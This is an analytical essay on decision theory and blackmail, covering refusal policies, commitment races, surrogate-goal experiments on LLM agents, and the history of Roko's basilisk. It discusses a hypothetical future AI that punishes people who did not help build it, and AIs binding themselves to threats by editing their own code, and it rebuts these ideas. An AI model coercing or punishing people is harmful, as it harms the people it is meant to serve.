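Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which the threat is certain to be credible. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both him and his victim. He has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, he can't stop it himself, and it will stop only if the victim pays him $1,000 within 24 hours. He therefore runs it only if he is confident that she will pay, and he predicts her perfectly. When the program starts, it sends her a letter.

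CDT and EDT agents pay the blackmailer because the program is already running and they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows that they reason this way, so threatening them is safe. Both kinds of agent would have paid beforehand for a way to commit themselves to refusing.

An FDT agent chooses what her decision function outputs if a letter arrives. The blackmailer foresees the output and runs the program only if it is "pay". She would lose $1,000 by paying and nothing by refusing, so she refuses. A TDT agent also refuses if she treats the letter's arrival as depending on her output, as Yudkowsky's hitchhiker treats his arrival in the city. If she treats the letter's arrival as fixed, she pays.

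Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who, 0.09% of the time, wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000) and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent still refuses. If the blackmailer misjudges her, she refuses even after receiving the letter and loses $1,000,000, which is the kind of refusal that Schwarz finds insane.

They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This must be a misprint, because refusing would then cost only $110. The two policies cost the same at 0.1%, so they probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100. Either way, the example in the paper that introduced FDT to philosophers implies that an FDT agent should pay a blackmailer who misjudges refusers more than once in a thousand times.

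### Old copies and honest letters

The case comes from Soares and Fallenstein, who used larger sums. In their version, a researcher can release a virus that will cost him and a stock-trading AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. A CDT agent pays once the virus is out, but if it had been asked to design an agent for this situation, it would have built one that refuses.

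Soares and Fallenstein show that letting the agent rewrite itself in time does not always solve this problem. Suppose the researcher steals a copy of the agent's original program, and the agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He uses the copy to predict what the agent will do with that chance. A CDT agent leaves itself as it is, because nothing it does now can alter the copy. If the researcher already expects it to pay, a rewritten agent that refuses would lose $150 million, while the old one would lose only $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the improvement.

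EDT agents have an extra weakness, because someone can take their money without threatening them. Suppose a trading agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent's choices learns whether the scandal is real. He sends the agent a letter in only two cases, when there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or when there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The letter explains all this and asks for $100 million. An EDT agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, so it pays.

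An agent that would pay gets the letter in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal. Its average loss is

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

An agent that would refuse to pay gets the letter only if the scandal is real, and loses $0.6 million on average. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether there was a scandal. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence doesn't help here, because an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

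### How good must the forecast be?

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay. A blackmailer who can also misjudge payers gives a more general answer. Suppose that yielding to him costs $1,000, that he always punishes refusal, and that the punishment costs $10,000. He predicts each person's policy with accuracy *q* and threatens only the people he expects to yield. A refuser receives a threat when he misjudges her, and a yielder receives one when he judges her correctly, so their average costs are

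Refuse: $10,000 × (1 − q)

Yield: $1,000 × q

Refusing is cheaper when 10,000 < 11,000q, which means that *q* must be above 10/11, or about 0.91.

Now suppose that 10% of blackmailers threaten everyone, whatever they expect. The costs become

Refuse: 0.1 × $10,000 + 0.9 × $10,000 × (1 − q)

Yield: 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 × q

| Accuracy of forecast | Refuse, if all are selective | Yield, if all are selective | Refuse, if 10% threaten everyone | Yield, if 10% threaten everyone |
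|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $2,000 | $800 | $2,800 | $820 |
| 0.95 | $500 | $950 | $1,450 | $955 |
| 0.99 | $100 | $990 | $1,090 | $991 |
| 1.00 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

When one blackmailer in ten threatens everyone, refusing is never the better policy, and even perfect forecasts by the rest only make it equal to yielding. If their forecasts have an accuracy of 0.95, the share of blackmailers who must threaten everyone before the advice changes from refusing to yielding is less than one in twenty.

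The size of the punishment relative to the demand also matters. If all blackmailers are selective, and punishment costs *D* and yielding costs *c*, refusing is cheaper only when *q* is above D/(D + c). The threshold is 0.6 for the sums in the virus case, $150 million and $100 million, and about 0.999 for a million dollars against a thousand. If the punishment is a million times worse than the demand, refusing is cheaper only if the blackmailer is wrong no more than about once in a million times. Refusal is therefore hardest to justify against the most frightening threats, unless the victim has another reason to think that nobody will carry them out.

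An agent who refuses threats but receives one anyway has learned something about who sent it. In the example with an accuracy of 0.95, 10% of blackmailers threaten her because they threaten everyone, and another 4.5% do so because they wrongly predict that she will give in. There is therefore a 69% chance that her blackmailer threatens everyone and could not have been deterred. An FDT agent who can't tell the two kinds apart has to pick one response for both. If she can, she can yield to those who threaten everyone and refuse the rest, at an average cost of $550, which is less than she would lose by always yielding or always refusing. But selective blackmailers then have a reason to pretend that they threaten everyone, or to start doing so.

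"Never give in" therefore follows from FDT only under certain conditions. Readers often remember only the slogan, and the Zizians, a group tied to killings, made refusal to surrender a principle. A 2026 forum essay, *Iran and FDT*, credits FDT with one of the strongest formal arguments for never giving in to threats, but objects that Iran, the state that comes closest to following this advice, is much worse off than it needs to be. One country's troubles are weak evidence about the theory, since nobody knows how Iran would have fared with another policy. But the example does raise the right practical question, which is whether a state's adversaries choose their threats by forecasting its response and drop them when they expect refusal.

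### Who commits first?

A victim who commits to refusing removes the blackmailer's incentive to threaten her, provided he learns of it before committing himself to threaten everyone. If he commits first, she no longer gains by refusing. Each therefore wants to commit first, and Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) argues that this could push agents into making commitments far too early.

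His argument concerns agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and who won't retaliate, and cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others set. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver now has to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

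An agent commits "first" if she does so before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of who acts earlier in time, and she may learn it simply by thinking about him. More thought would help her choose a better commitment, but it may also lead her to discover his, and then she has to adapt to it. She therefore has an incentive to commit while she still knows little. Adopting an updateless theory is like making many commitments at once. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo recalls resolving to be updateless as soon as he learned of the idea, and says he is glad that he couldn't bind himself.

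One possible defence is to give in only some of the time. Suppose two players can share $10 if they agree on a split. One has committed to demanding $6, and the other thinks $5 each is fair. If she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, his average winnings are slightly below $6 × 5/6 = $5, so he would have done better to ask for the fair share. However, they still lose the whole $10 about one time in six, and a player who bound himself before considering her response won't back down.

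The problem has no generally accepted solution. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could escape another agent's influence by not simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method might stop a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one, but he thinks AI systems may be more exposed to it than people are, since they could make binding commitments by editing their own code.

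Some researchers try to make failed threats less harmful without settling who should win. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested one such method on language models. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, which is as likely to work and costs her the same. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. Unlike a commitment never to give in, this doesn't leave Alice worse off, but she has to believe that the agent has the added goal.

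The researchers generated scenarios with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then filtered and corrected them by hand, leaving 101. In each scenario they compared how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat and to the money-burning one. Simply telling the model about the added goal worked much less well than either fine-tuning it or having it translate the money-burning threat into an ordinary one for a fresh copy to answer. In early trials some models seemed inclined never to give in, and the researchers had to change the instructions to get more varied behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues write that it is unclear whether never giving in is a reasonable strategy. Models also often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, so they were hardly applying any decision theory carefully.

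### Telling a threat from an offer

In those scenarios, the researchers had already decided what counted as a threat. An agent who wants to refuse threats and still accept good offers has to work out for herself which are which, and she can't do that from the payoffs alone.

Suppose a factory owner says he will stop polluting a river if the town pays him. This is an offer if he would have polluted the river anyway, because that is the cheapest way to run the factory, and a threat if he started polluting it only to collect the payment. The town faces the same two outcomes and the same price in both cases. The cases differ in what he would have done with no hope of being paid, which the town can't observe.

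The post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, from about December 2010, suggests, roughly, that in this default people spend fewer resources on influencing others and more on what they want for its own sake, but admits, "I don't see it clearly". The suggestion fits the factory but fits a strike less well, because workers stop working in order to influence their employer, and many people would not call that blackmail.

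*Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from bargaining by their effect on other people. Giving in to extortion encourages others to harm you, while a successful bargain encourages them to trade with you. An FDT agent can use this difference without a definition of "threat". Parfit's driver and the blackmailer both want $1,000 and predict whether they will get it. The driver leaves the man in the desert if she expects him to refuse, whereas the blackmailer leaves his victim alone if he expects a refusal. The FDT agent therefore pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer, by the same calculation. But the agent has to know what each would do if they expected a refusal, which brings back the problem of the default.

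Two agents that both mean to resist bullying can end up fighting because they define bullying differently. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each bind themselves to punish unfair demands. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

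Suppose each AI could gain at most $10 million from a deal, and every dollar the first gains costs the second 50 cents. If the first gains *x* million, the second gains 10 − x/2 million. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, x(10 − x/2), which is highest at x = 10, so the first AI gets $10 million and the second gets $5 million. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about $6.67 million. If the first AI uses the Nash standard and the second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard, the first will ask for $10 million in good faith, and the second will treat this as bullying and punish it.

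### Threats between minds that never meet

An acausal threat is a supposed threat between agents who cannot communicate and who only reason about or predict each other. The victim receives no message, so unlike an ordinary blackmail victim, she has to work out for herself that somebody would punish her, what he wants and what he would do. The threatener has to predict that she has worked this out and how she would respond.

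The threatener also needs a reason to carry out the punishment. By the time he can punish the victim, she has already complied or refused, so a CDT agent in his place would usually gain nothing by doing it. Punishing her makes sense only if he has bound himself to do it, or if, like a UDT or FDT agent, he considers how his policy affects people who predict him. The reasoning that leads a victim to refuse can therefore also give a threatener a motive to punish.

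That motive depends on how she responds to his real policy. Let *b* be what he gains if she complies and *k* what it costs him to punish her. Let p₁ be the probability that she complies if he really would punish refusal, and p₀ the probability that she complies if he would not. A policy of punishing is worth p₁b − (1 − p₁)k to him and a policy of not punishing is worth p₀b, so he gains by punishing only if

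(p₁ − p₀) × b > (1 − p₁) × k

Suppose the target's compliance is worth $1,000 to the threatener and punishing her costs him $100. If his policy of punishing refusal raises her chance of complying from 1% to 5%, he gains $40 on average from her extra compliance and spends $95 on punishment, so the policy loses him money. If it raises the chance from 1% to 11%, he gains $100 and spends $89, so he comes out $11 ahead.

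If she can't tell what he would really do, p₁ equals p₀, and punishing her only costs him money. This is true even if she is frightened and complies, because she would have complied with an imaginary threatener too. The two probabilities are also equal if she never thinks of him, or if she would refuse whatever she concluded about him. An acausal threat therefore needs a victim who thinks about the threatener, can tell what he would really do, and would change her behaviour because of it. In Roko's basilisk, the victims would have to do all of this before the machine that is supposed to threaten them exists.

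Even two agents who could predict each other this well would face the commitment race. Each would want to commit before considering the other's policy, she to refusing and he to punishing. They cannot exchange messages, so neither can announce a commitment first, and decision theorists have no agreed rule for which of them should adapt to the other.

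## What was Roko's argument, and where does it fail?

Roko's basilisk is an acausal threat by a well-meaning artificial intelligence that nobody has built yet. Roko, a prolific LessWrong contributor who was then an intern at Yudkowsky's institute, posted the argument on 23 July 2010 under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The burden fell on people who felt they should give everything they could to reducing existential risks (human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, so most people know it from excerpts and retellings. The name came later, from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because the argument supposedly endangers anyone who hears it.

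### The AI that Roko had in mind

In 2010 Yudkowsky's institute hoped to build an AI that would pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an idea he had described in 2004. Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on the wishes they would share. This would allow for moral progress, and programmers would not have to write down a complete list of human values. Yudkowsky called the proposal obsolete soon after describing it, but people were still discussing it as a plan when Roko wrote.

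Roko considered what might happen if such an AI took charge and the future went well. He feared that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks but gave less than their entire disposable income. People who had ignored the subject would enjoy the good future, while many of those who had tried to help, perhaps the less generous half, would live in hell. His reasoning needs six premises:

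1. People may build an AI powerful enough to control the future, and it may pursue humanity's CEV.
2. This AI would want people to have built it sooner, because it could then have prevented more deaths, and because humanity might have destroyed itself in the meantime.
3. People alive now can make its creation earlier or more likely, mainly by giving money.
4. Some of them have thought about the AI well enough to anticipate what it would do, and it will be able to work out who they were and how they made their decisions.
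5. The AI follows a decision theory that can recommend punishing people even after they have made the choice that the threat was supposed to influence.
6. It weighs harms and benefits as a utilitarian would, so it will hurt a few people badly if enough others gain.

If all six hold, the AI might punish people who knew what was at stake and contributed less than they could. Roko expected it to single out those who had considered this possibility, since they had the best chance of simulating its program in their heads. He admitted this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

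### What Roko concluded

The post's title refers to a cheap way Roko proposed to satisfy the AI. Yudkowsky and many LessWrong members accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which everything that could happen does happen in some branch of the universe. On this view, a person who buys a lottery ticket will win in some branch. Roko argued that if she has firmly resolved to donate her winnings, she has kept her side of the bargain for the price of the ticket.

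In the comments, Roko drew a more important conclusion, that the institute should replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people who work to reduce existential risk. Another commenter objected that threats of torture would bring the institute a mob with pitchforks, not donations. Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. Editors of the Alignment Forum's wiki summarise his conclusion as a warning never to build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about CEV.

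Most retellings reverse this. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents a choice between helping to create the AI and risking eternal punishment for refusing. The blogger Siggy, in *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), presents it as an argument for giving all one's money to MIRI. Both versions start from Roko's claim that a certain AI would punish people who didn't help to build it. That claim gives someone a reason to help only if she expects others to build the AI anyway. People who can still choose the design can avoid the punishment more easily by building something else. The lottery ticket probably encouraged the misreading, because buying it means complying.

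### Would a benevolent AI do this?

About 150,000 people die every day. If a threat brought the AI's creation forward by one day, a strict utilitarian could weigh those lives against the suffering of a few hundred donors and decide that the threat was worth making.

But CEV is supposed to capture what people would want on reflection, and it need not be utilitarian. Yudkowsky argued that torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values, so an AI that used them would not be carrying out humanity's wishes. He said there was about zero probability that a friendly AI would torture people who hadn't helped bring it into existence, and that if he had expected a design to do this, he would have built a different one. Roko himself said the punishment would be unjust, and most people would presumably agree, which supports Yudkowsky's argument.

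This objection holds under every decision theory, because it is about the AI's goals. It defeats the argument as a criticism of CEV, at least if CEV works as intended. But it doesn't rule out a similar threat from an AI with other goals, which might also prefer to have existed sooner.

The argument has another difficulty if the AI arrives after its targets have died. The AI would then have to punish simulated copies of them, and the threat would frighten only people who regard such a copy as themselves or care what happens to it. Many LessWrong members thought that an exact copy of a person would be that person. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* points out that an AI able to recreate people for punishment should also be able to recreate those who died before it could save them. The deaths that occur each day before it is built would then give it much less reason to want to have been built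 sooner. It would still have a reason to want people to reduce the risk of extinction, since it couldn't bring anyone back if humanity died out before building it.

### Why punish anyone afterwards?

Most LessWrong commenters rejected the argument in 2010, objecting mainly that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people after they had chosen whether to donate. This objection is decisive if the AI follows CDT. An EDT agent that already knows who donated wouldn't punish anyone either, because punishing people would not be evidence that more of them had donated.

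The objection is weaker against the theories Roko had in mind. The Alignment Forum wiki illustrates this with an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice has read the program and is certain that Bob will exist. If Bob uses CDT, she can see from his code that he won't bother to punish her for a past decision, so she keeps her money. If he uses a theory like UDT, he can treat her accurate model of him as another instance of his own computation. His policy of punishing then affects what she predicts, and so whether she pays.

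Yudkowsky conceded the point in a 2014 Reddit comment. He wrote that most challenges to the view that rational players always defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma also implicitly challenge this "first obvious reason" why the basilisk would fail. Anyone who thinks an agent should cooperate with its exact copy therefore needs a better objection to the basilisk than that the past is over.

The threat fits UDT and FDT better than TDT, which popular accounts usually blame for it. By the time the AI can punish anyone, it can look up what each person gave. A TDT agent that treats this record as fixed has no reason to punish, just as it has no reason to pay Omega after seeing the coin land tails. A UDT or FDT agent judges its policy as if the record could still have been different.

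### What the target would have to know

Bob can threaten Alice because she has his source code. Nobody in 2010 had the source code of a future superintelligence, or knew who would build it, what it would value or how it would make decisions. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody, himself included, knew enough to expose themselves to this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

He compared the threat to the prisoner's dilemma to explain why the target needs so much knowledge. Each player most wants to defect while the other cooperates. For the AI, "defecting" means letting people believe that it will punish them and then not using any resources to do so. To know whether the threat is real, a target has to rule this out, which she can do only by understanding the AI very well.

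Fear alone gives the AI no reason to punish. If 1,000 people read Roko's post and 30 of them give away all their money, the AI benefits from those 30 donations whether or not it later punishes the other 970. The 30 were reacting to a story about an AI, so their prediction would have been the same whatever the real AI decided. It is like a number pencilled on a drawing of a calculator, which would stay the same even if 678 × 987 had a different answer, while a working calculator would show the new answer.

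The strongest objection, because it holds under TDT and FDT as well as CDT, is that the machine would have no reason to punish anyone. An FDT agent has a reason to punish only if people's predictions depend on its decision function, and a frightened guess about an unknown machine doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky was reluctant to publish this objection in case somebody found a way around it. He also said he was withholding other obstacles, which nobody else can assess.

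### People who refuse

In his immediate reply to Roko in 2010, Yudkowsky said that people should accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore acausal blackmail, since ignoring it would remove the motive for it. He thought this was obvious, but admitted that a formal proof would require a better version of TDT.

A person can refuse the AI's threat without adopting TDT or FDT. RationalWiki's editors note that decision theories don't bind people, who can decline to act on a conclusion they find absurd. The AI would care only about how a person would actually respond, whatever theory she professes. Even a person who uses CDT gives in only to threats she believes, and she has no reason to believe this one if she thinks the AI uses CDT too.

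Refusal protects an individual only if the AI can distinguish her from people who would give in. RationalWiki's editors argue that an AI that can't predict her refusal doesn't have a good enough model of her to threaten her, or to create a copy that would count as her. This seems right for a threat aimed at one person. But an AI might adopt a single policy towards everyone who had read about it, and punish some refusers because the policy had led other readers to comply. The policy would still have to influence somebody, and readers have no way of knowing whether the AI has adopted it.

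One LessWrong commenter jokingly reversed the bargain, suggesting that people demand a vast reward for a half-hearted effort and threaten to build a machine that turns everything into paperclips if the AI refuses. The AI does need people to create it, so they also have something to bargain with, and Roko's premises give no reason why only the AI can make threats.

### Rival machines and Pascal's wager

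Yudkowsky also pointed out in the original discussion that it is just as reasonable to imagine an AI with the opposite demands. RationalWiki's editors give the example of AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, which hates humanity for having made it. Anyone who expects a machine like AM should try to prevent AI from being built, and donating money to build it could be the worst thing they could do.

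Roko thought the size of the stakes could make up for a low probability. When a commenter doubted that his AI had even one chance in a billion of existing, Roko asked why the number should be so small and added that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. Multiplied by one in a billion, that still leaves 10⁴¹ lives. But if an AI with opposite demands is equally likely and the stakes are the same, it contributes −10⁴¹, and the total is zero. If the two aren't equally likely, the answer depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. This objection doesn't depend on any particular decision theory, since every agent who calculates expected utility has to count all the possibilities.

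Roko later put the risk at something like 1 in 500, which is about the chance that nine independent conditions all hold if each has a 50% probability (1 in 512). RationalWiki's editors list about a dozen conditions that the argument needs. They aren't all independent, so simply multiplying their probabilities isn't valid, but some are much less than 50% likely, especially the condition that a human can usefully model a superintelligence.

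The same weakness appears in Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as Christians even if they doubt that God exists, because they can lose only a finite amount and might gain an infinite reward. Critics reply that there could be other gods, including one who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. According to RationalWiki, Roko compared his argument to the wager in 2020 and said that the "many gods" reply refutes both.

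Roko's argument also differs from Pascal's wager in whom it threatens. Pascal addressed everyone, whereas Roko's AI would punish only people who knew about the danger. Roko asked for much more money, promised no reward beyond escaping punishment, and described a punishment that was terrible but not infinite. Pascal's God exists or doesn't exist regardless of what people do, but people can choose not to build Roko's AI, so the threat of punishment could lead Roko to oppose building it.

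The anthropologist Beth Singler studied these resemblances in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). She treats the expectation that a superintelligence will be a being with aims of its own as an example of implicit religion, a commitment that takes a religious form among people who may not consider it religious. She found LessWrong members a striking case because many of them openly rejected religion and contrasted it with the rationality they hoped to perfect. RationalWiki's editors add that some Christian and Islamic theologians similarly believe God will spare people who never heard the true religion but condemn those who heard it and rejected it. A religious structure doesn't make the argument false, but it may help explain why people who retell it so often turn a criticism of one AI design into a demand for devotion.

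### Attempts to revive the argument

Some LessWrong members have defended milder versions. One expected a future AI to reward people who had helped make the world safer, perhaps by doubling their income or naming a street after them, and not to punish anyone. This version avoids the objection that a benevolent AI wouldn't torture people. It also needs no unusual decision theory, because an AI that shared human values might reward its helpers out of gratitude.

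A later LessWrong post argued that the threat may work on humans after all. The post dropped CEV and assumed only that the AI's goals give it a reason to want to exist. The AI might search old internet records for people who had considered the argument and defied it, then punish simulations of them. If punishment took many resources, the AI could carry it out in only a small share of possible worlds. But that would weaken the threat, because to someone who weighs outcomes by their probability, torture in one world in a million counts for a millionth as much as torture in all of them.

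The author also tried to answer Yudkowsky's objection about knowledge, arguing that a person needs to understand only the short chain of reasoning that leads to the threat, not the AI's whole mind, and that this reasoning is simple enough for humans to follow. But the author recognised that the AI could go through the same reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind, note that people would find it convincing, and then ignore it. A person who follows the reasoning therefore can't tell whether the AI would act on it. The author replied that if the AI can discard the reasoning, people were mistaken to think it sound. This doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's objection, because people can't check whether they are making that mistake.

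Roko had asked other LessWrong members for counterarguments before writing the post. One said that even if a powerful AI had good reasons to adopt an acausal theory, those reasons would apply only to bargains that began after it adopted the theory, not to choices people had made earlier. Roko answered that the AI should think of itself as choosing for every possible world where the same reasoning occurs. This answer assumes that the AI already accepts something like UDT, which a CDT agent deciding whether to change its program would not.

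Another member replied that many possible AIs would compete to influence people, so it wouldn't make sense to obey any one of them, and the others would have an incentive to punish anyone who did. Roko expected machines that capable to settle their differences by acausal cooperation. Even if they did, people today wouldn't know what the machines had agreed on.

The post also considers whether powerful minds might share a norm against such threats, since any of them could meet a stronger one. The author found this comforting but inconclusive, because machines might exclude humans from the norm, much as humans exclude the animals they eat.

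The author ended by noting that LessWrong members reject the basilisk without agreeing on why, and inferred that the question was still open. Because the possible suffering was so great, the author thought that someone who had already considered the argument in depth should help speed up AI. This repeats Pascal's reasoning and ignores rival machines that would punish that person for helping. Disagreement about the best objection also doesn't show that the argument might withstand all of them. The argument fails if any one of its premises is false, so critics who each reject a different premise can all be right.

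## What happened when the post was deleted?

Yudkowsky first replied to Roko publicly, in a comment that LessWrong's wiki reproduces in *Roko's basilisk*. He quoted Roko's remark that one person at the institute had had terrible nightmares about the idea, then called Roko an idiot. In capital letters, he told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, saying that only such thinking could give the machines a motive to carry out a threat. He then deleted the post and the discussion beneath it, and banned the subject from the forum for about five years.

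Yudkowsky said the ban was meant to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to punish anyone who thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone else knew enough to think about them in that much detail, and wasn't sure that he did himself. To readers who wondered why he was writing in capital letters, he explained that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". This explanation gave people who had missed the post a reason to look for it.

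Yudkowsky did not ban Roko, who deleted his own account soon afterwards.

### Arguments among members

Yudkowsky kept removing comments that repeated the idea, and members argued about it for the rest of 2010. Some of his critics shared his caution. One thought the idea would do most readers more harm than good, but still called the deletion a mistake because the alarm had led more people to read about the idea than would have if Yudkowsky had left the post alone.

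The oddest protest was *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (karma is the score members get from one another's votes). Its author, waitingforgodel, had promised seven weeks earlier to raise existential risk by 0.0001% whenever anyone censored a post or comment on LessWrong. Yudkowsky deleted a post, and waitingforgodel claimed to have carried out the threat 20 minutes later, with an email or phone call to draw attention to a law. With about 6.9 billion people then alive, an extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean about 6,900 expected deaths. Nobody could measure so small a change, so the threat was hardly credible. Still, a member of a forum devoted to decision theory had committed to a punishment in advance and claimed to have carried it out even though it had deterred no one. Waitingforgodel was also building a website to republish posts as moderators deleted them.

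Members also disagreed about whether timeless decision theory was to blame. Vladimir Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging, thought the deletion was easy to explain if Yudkowsky accepted an acausal theory and acted on it. A critic answered that a theory which produced such a bad result in a real case was probably a bad theory, even if it did well against the imaginary Omega. Another member replied that the theory mattered only to whether thinking about the idea was dangerous, and that the rest was ordinary human haste. That reply seems right, because TDT's formula doesn't predict how forum members will react to a public deletion, and a CDT agent who thought the post harmful would also have had to guess how they would react.

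One of Yudkowsky's supporters argued that he had earned members' trust on other subjects, so they should trust him on the one question where giving his reasons might do harm. An opponent replied that experts tend to be overconfident just outside their own field, and that the decision to delete the post depended on predicting people, not on game theory. Another opponent listed distinguished scientists with eccentric beliefs. The supporter objected that such examples are easy to collect and don't show how often experts are wrong.

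Yudkowsky asked one critic whether the critic's theory required Yudkowsky and several long-standing members to be "really stupid" about something obvious. But he also conceded that he had botched the censorship, and that he should have said nothing in public and privately asked Roko to take the post down. Roko replied that he would have done so.

### RationalWiki, MetaFilter and Slate

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about it to RationalWiki's article about LessWrong. RationalWiki is a volunteer-written site that is sarcastic about most of its subjects. The editor wrote that Yudkowsky was protecting people from an idea so horrible that knowing about it made it more likely to come true, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." According to LessWrong's wiki, the editor inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. The paragraph grew into a separate article,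 which was the main source on the episode for several years because LessWrong members could not discuss it on their own site. RationalWiki also kept a copy of the deleted post, and Singler cites that copy in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*.

The story had spread to the discussion site MetaFilter by 15 June 2014, when a member posted *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). The post quotes a claim that some LessWrong members were trying to work out how to erase evidence of themselves, so that no future AI could copy and torture them. It also reports that Yudkowsky thought the basilisk wouldn't work but refused to explain why.

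In July, Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach wrote that Yudkowsky censored the subject because he thought the idea itself was dangerous, which is fairly close to the explanation Yudkowsky gave the following month. Auerbach did not claim that Yudkowsky expected the machine to exist. But he wrote that "at least some" members accepted all the beliefs that made the basilisk a threat, and he repeated a friend's remark that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". He presented TDT as the belief that exposed people to the blackmail, without mentioning that Yudkowsky thought its followers should ignore such threats. He also described giving in to the basilisk as taking the "two-box deal", although a TDT agent takes one box.

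### Yudkowsky's explanation and Bensinger's correction

Yudkowsky gave his own account on Reddit, and Singler's references date one of his comments there to 4 August 2014, a few weeks after the Slate article. He wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had promptly published it. He said he had never believed that an AI built to follow CEV would torture anyone. He removed the post because he feared that some unknown variant of the argument might work and saw no benefit to anyone in reading such ideas.

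Yudkowsky compared the case to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which a man paints a wall with a "basilisk", an image that kills people who see it. In his telling, the villains paint such images and the good characters try to clean them off. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he also called removing the post "a huge mistake".

Later in 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in a strip about another popular subject on LessWrong, whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement. Members expected the strip to bring curious visitors. In the forum's thread about it, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one member suggested a page setting out what they actually thought about the basilisk, since RationalWiki's article was firmly at the top of Google's results.

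LessWrong's wiki eventually got a page on Roko's basilisk. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, announced it in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger 2015). He reported that the ban was no longer in effect, although moderators could still delete poor discussions. His main corrections were that members had promptly rejected Roko's argument and that Roko had not been asking for donations.

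Bensinger also tried to work out how the mistake about donations had spread. RationalWiki's editors described the basilisk as "an argument used" to get people to support certain ideas or even give money to them, but Bensinger found no example of anyone using it that way. Other sites then repeated the claim, which made it look better supported each time. He said the mistake matters to Yudkowsky's reputation because using a bad argument to extort money is much worse than owning a website where somebody once posted one. He blamed much of the mythology on LessWrong's moderators.

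His correction had a limited effect. In 2018 the basilisk became celebrity news because the entrepreneur Elon Musk had thought of a pun on "Rococo" and "Roko" and found that the musician Grimes had already used it in a music video. The Conversation reported on their romance and quoted Yudkowsky's 2010 comment. The quotation skips from "you idiot" to his remark about "a genuinely dangerous thought", leaving out his advice to ignore acausal blackmail and his doubt that anyone knew enough to become a victim.

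Two years later, Siggy was more careful in *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, writing that it was unclear how seriously LessWrong members had taken the idea, but that people did know about the ban.

As late as July 2026, West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* described people terrified by the basilisk as "True Believers". The blogger relied on a passage by Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs. Brown admits that some people who worry about AI reject every version of the argument, but still treats the story as a sign of what rationalists expect from a superintelligence. He quotes a sentence about the ban that also appears in LessWrong's wiki article. The article's preceding paragraph says members broadly rejected Roko's argument, but Brown's passage doesn't mention this.

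### Did Yudkowsky believe the argument?

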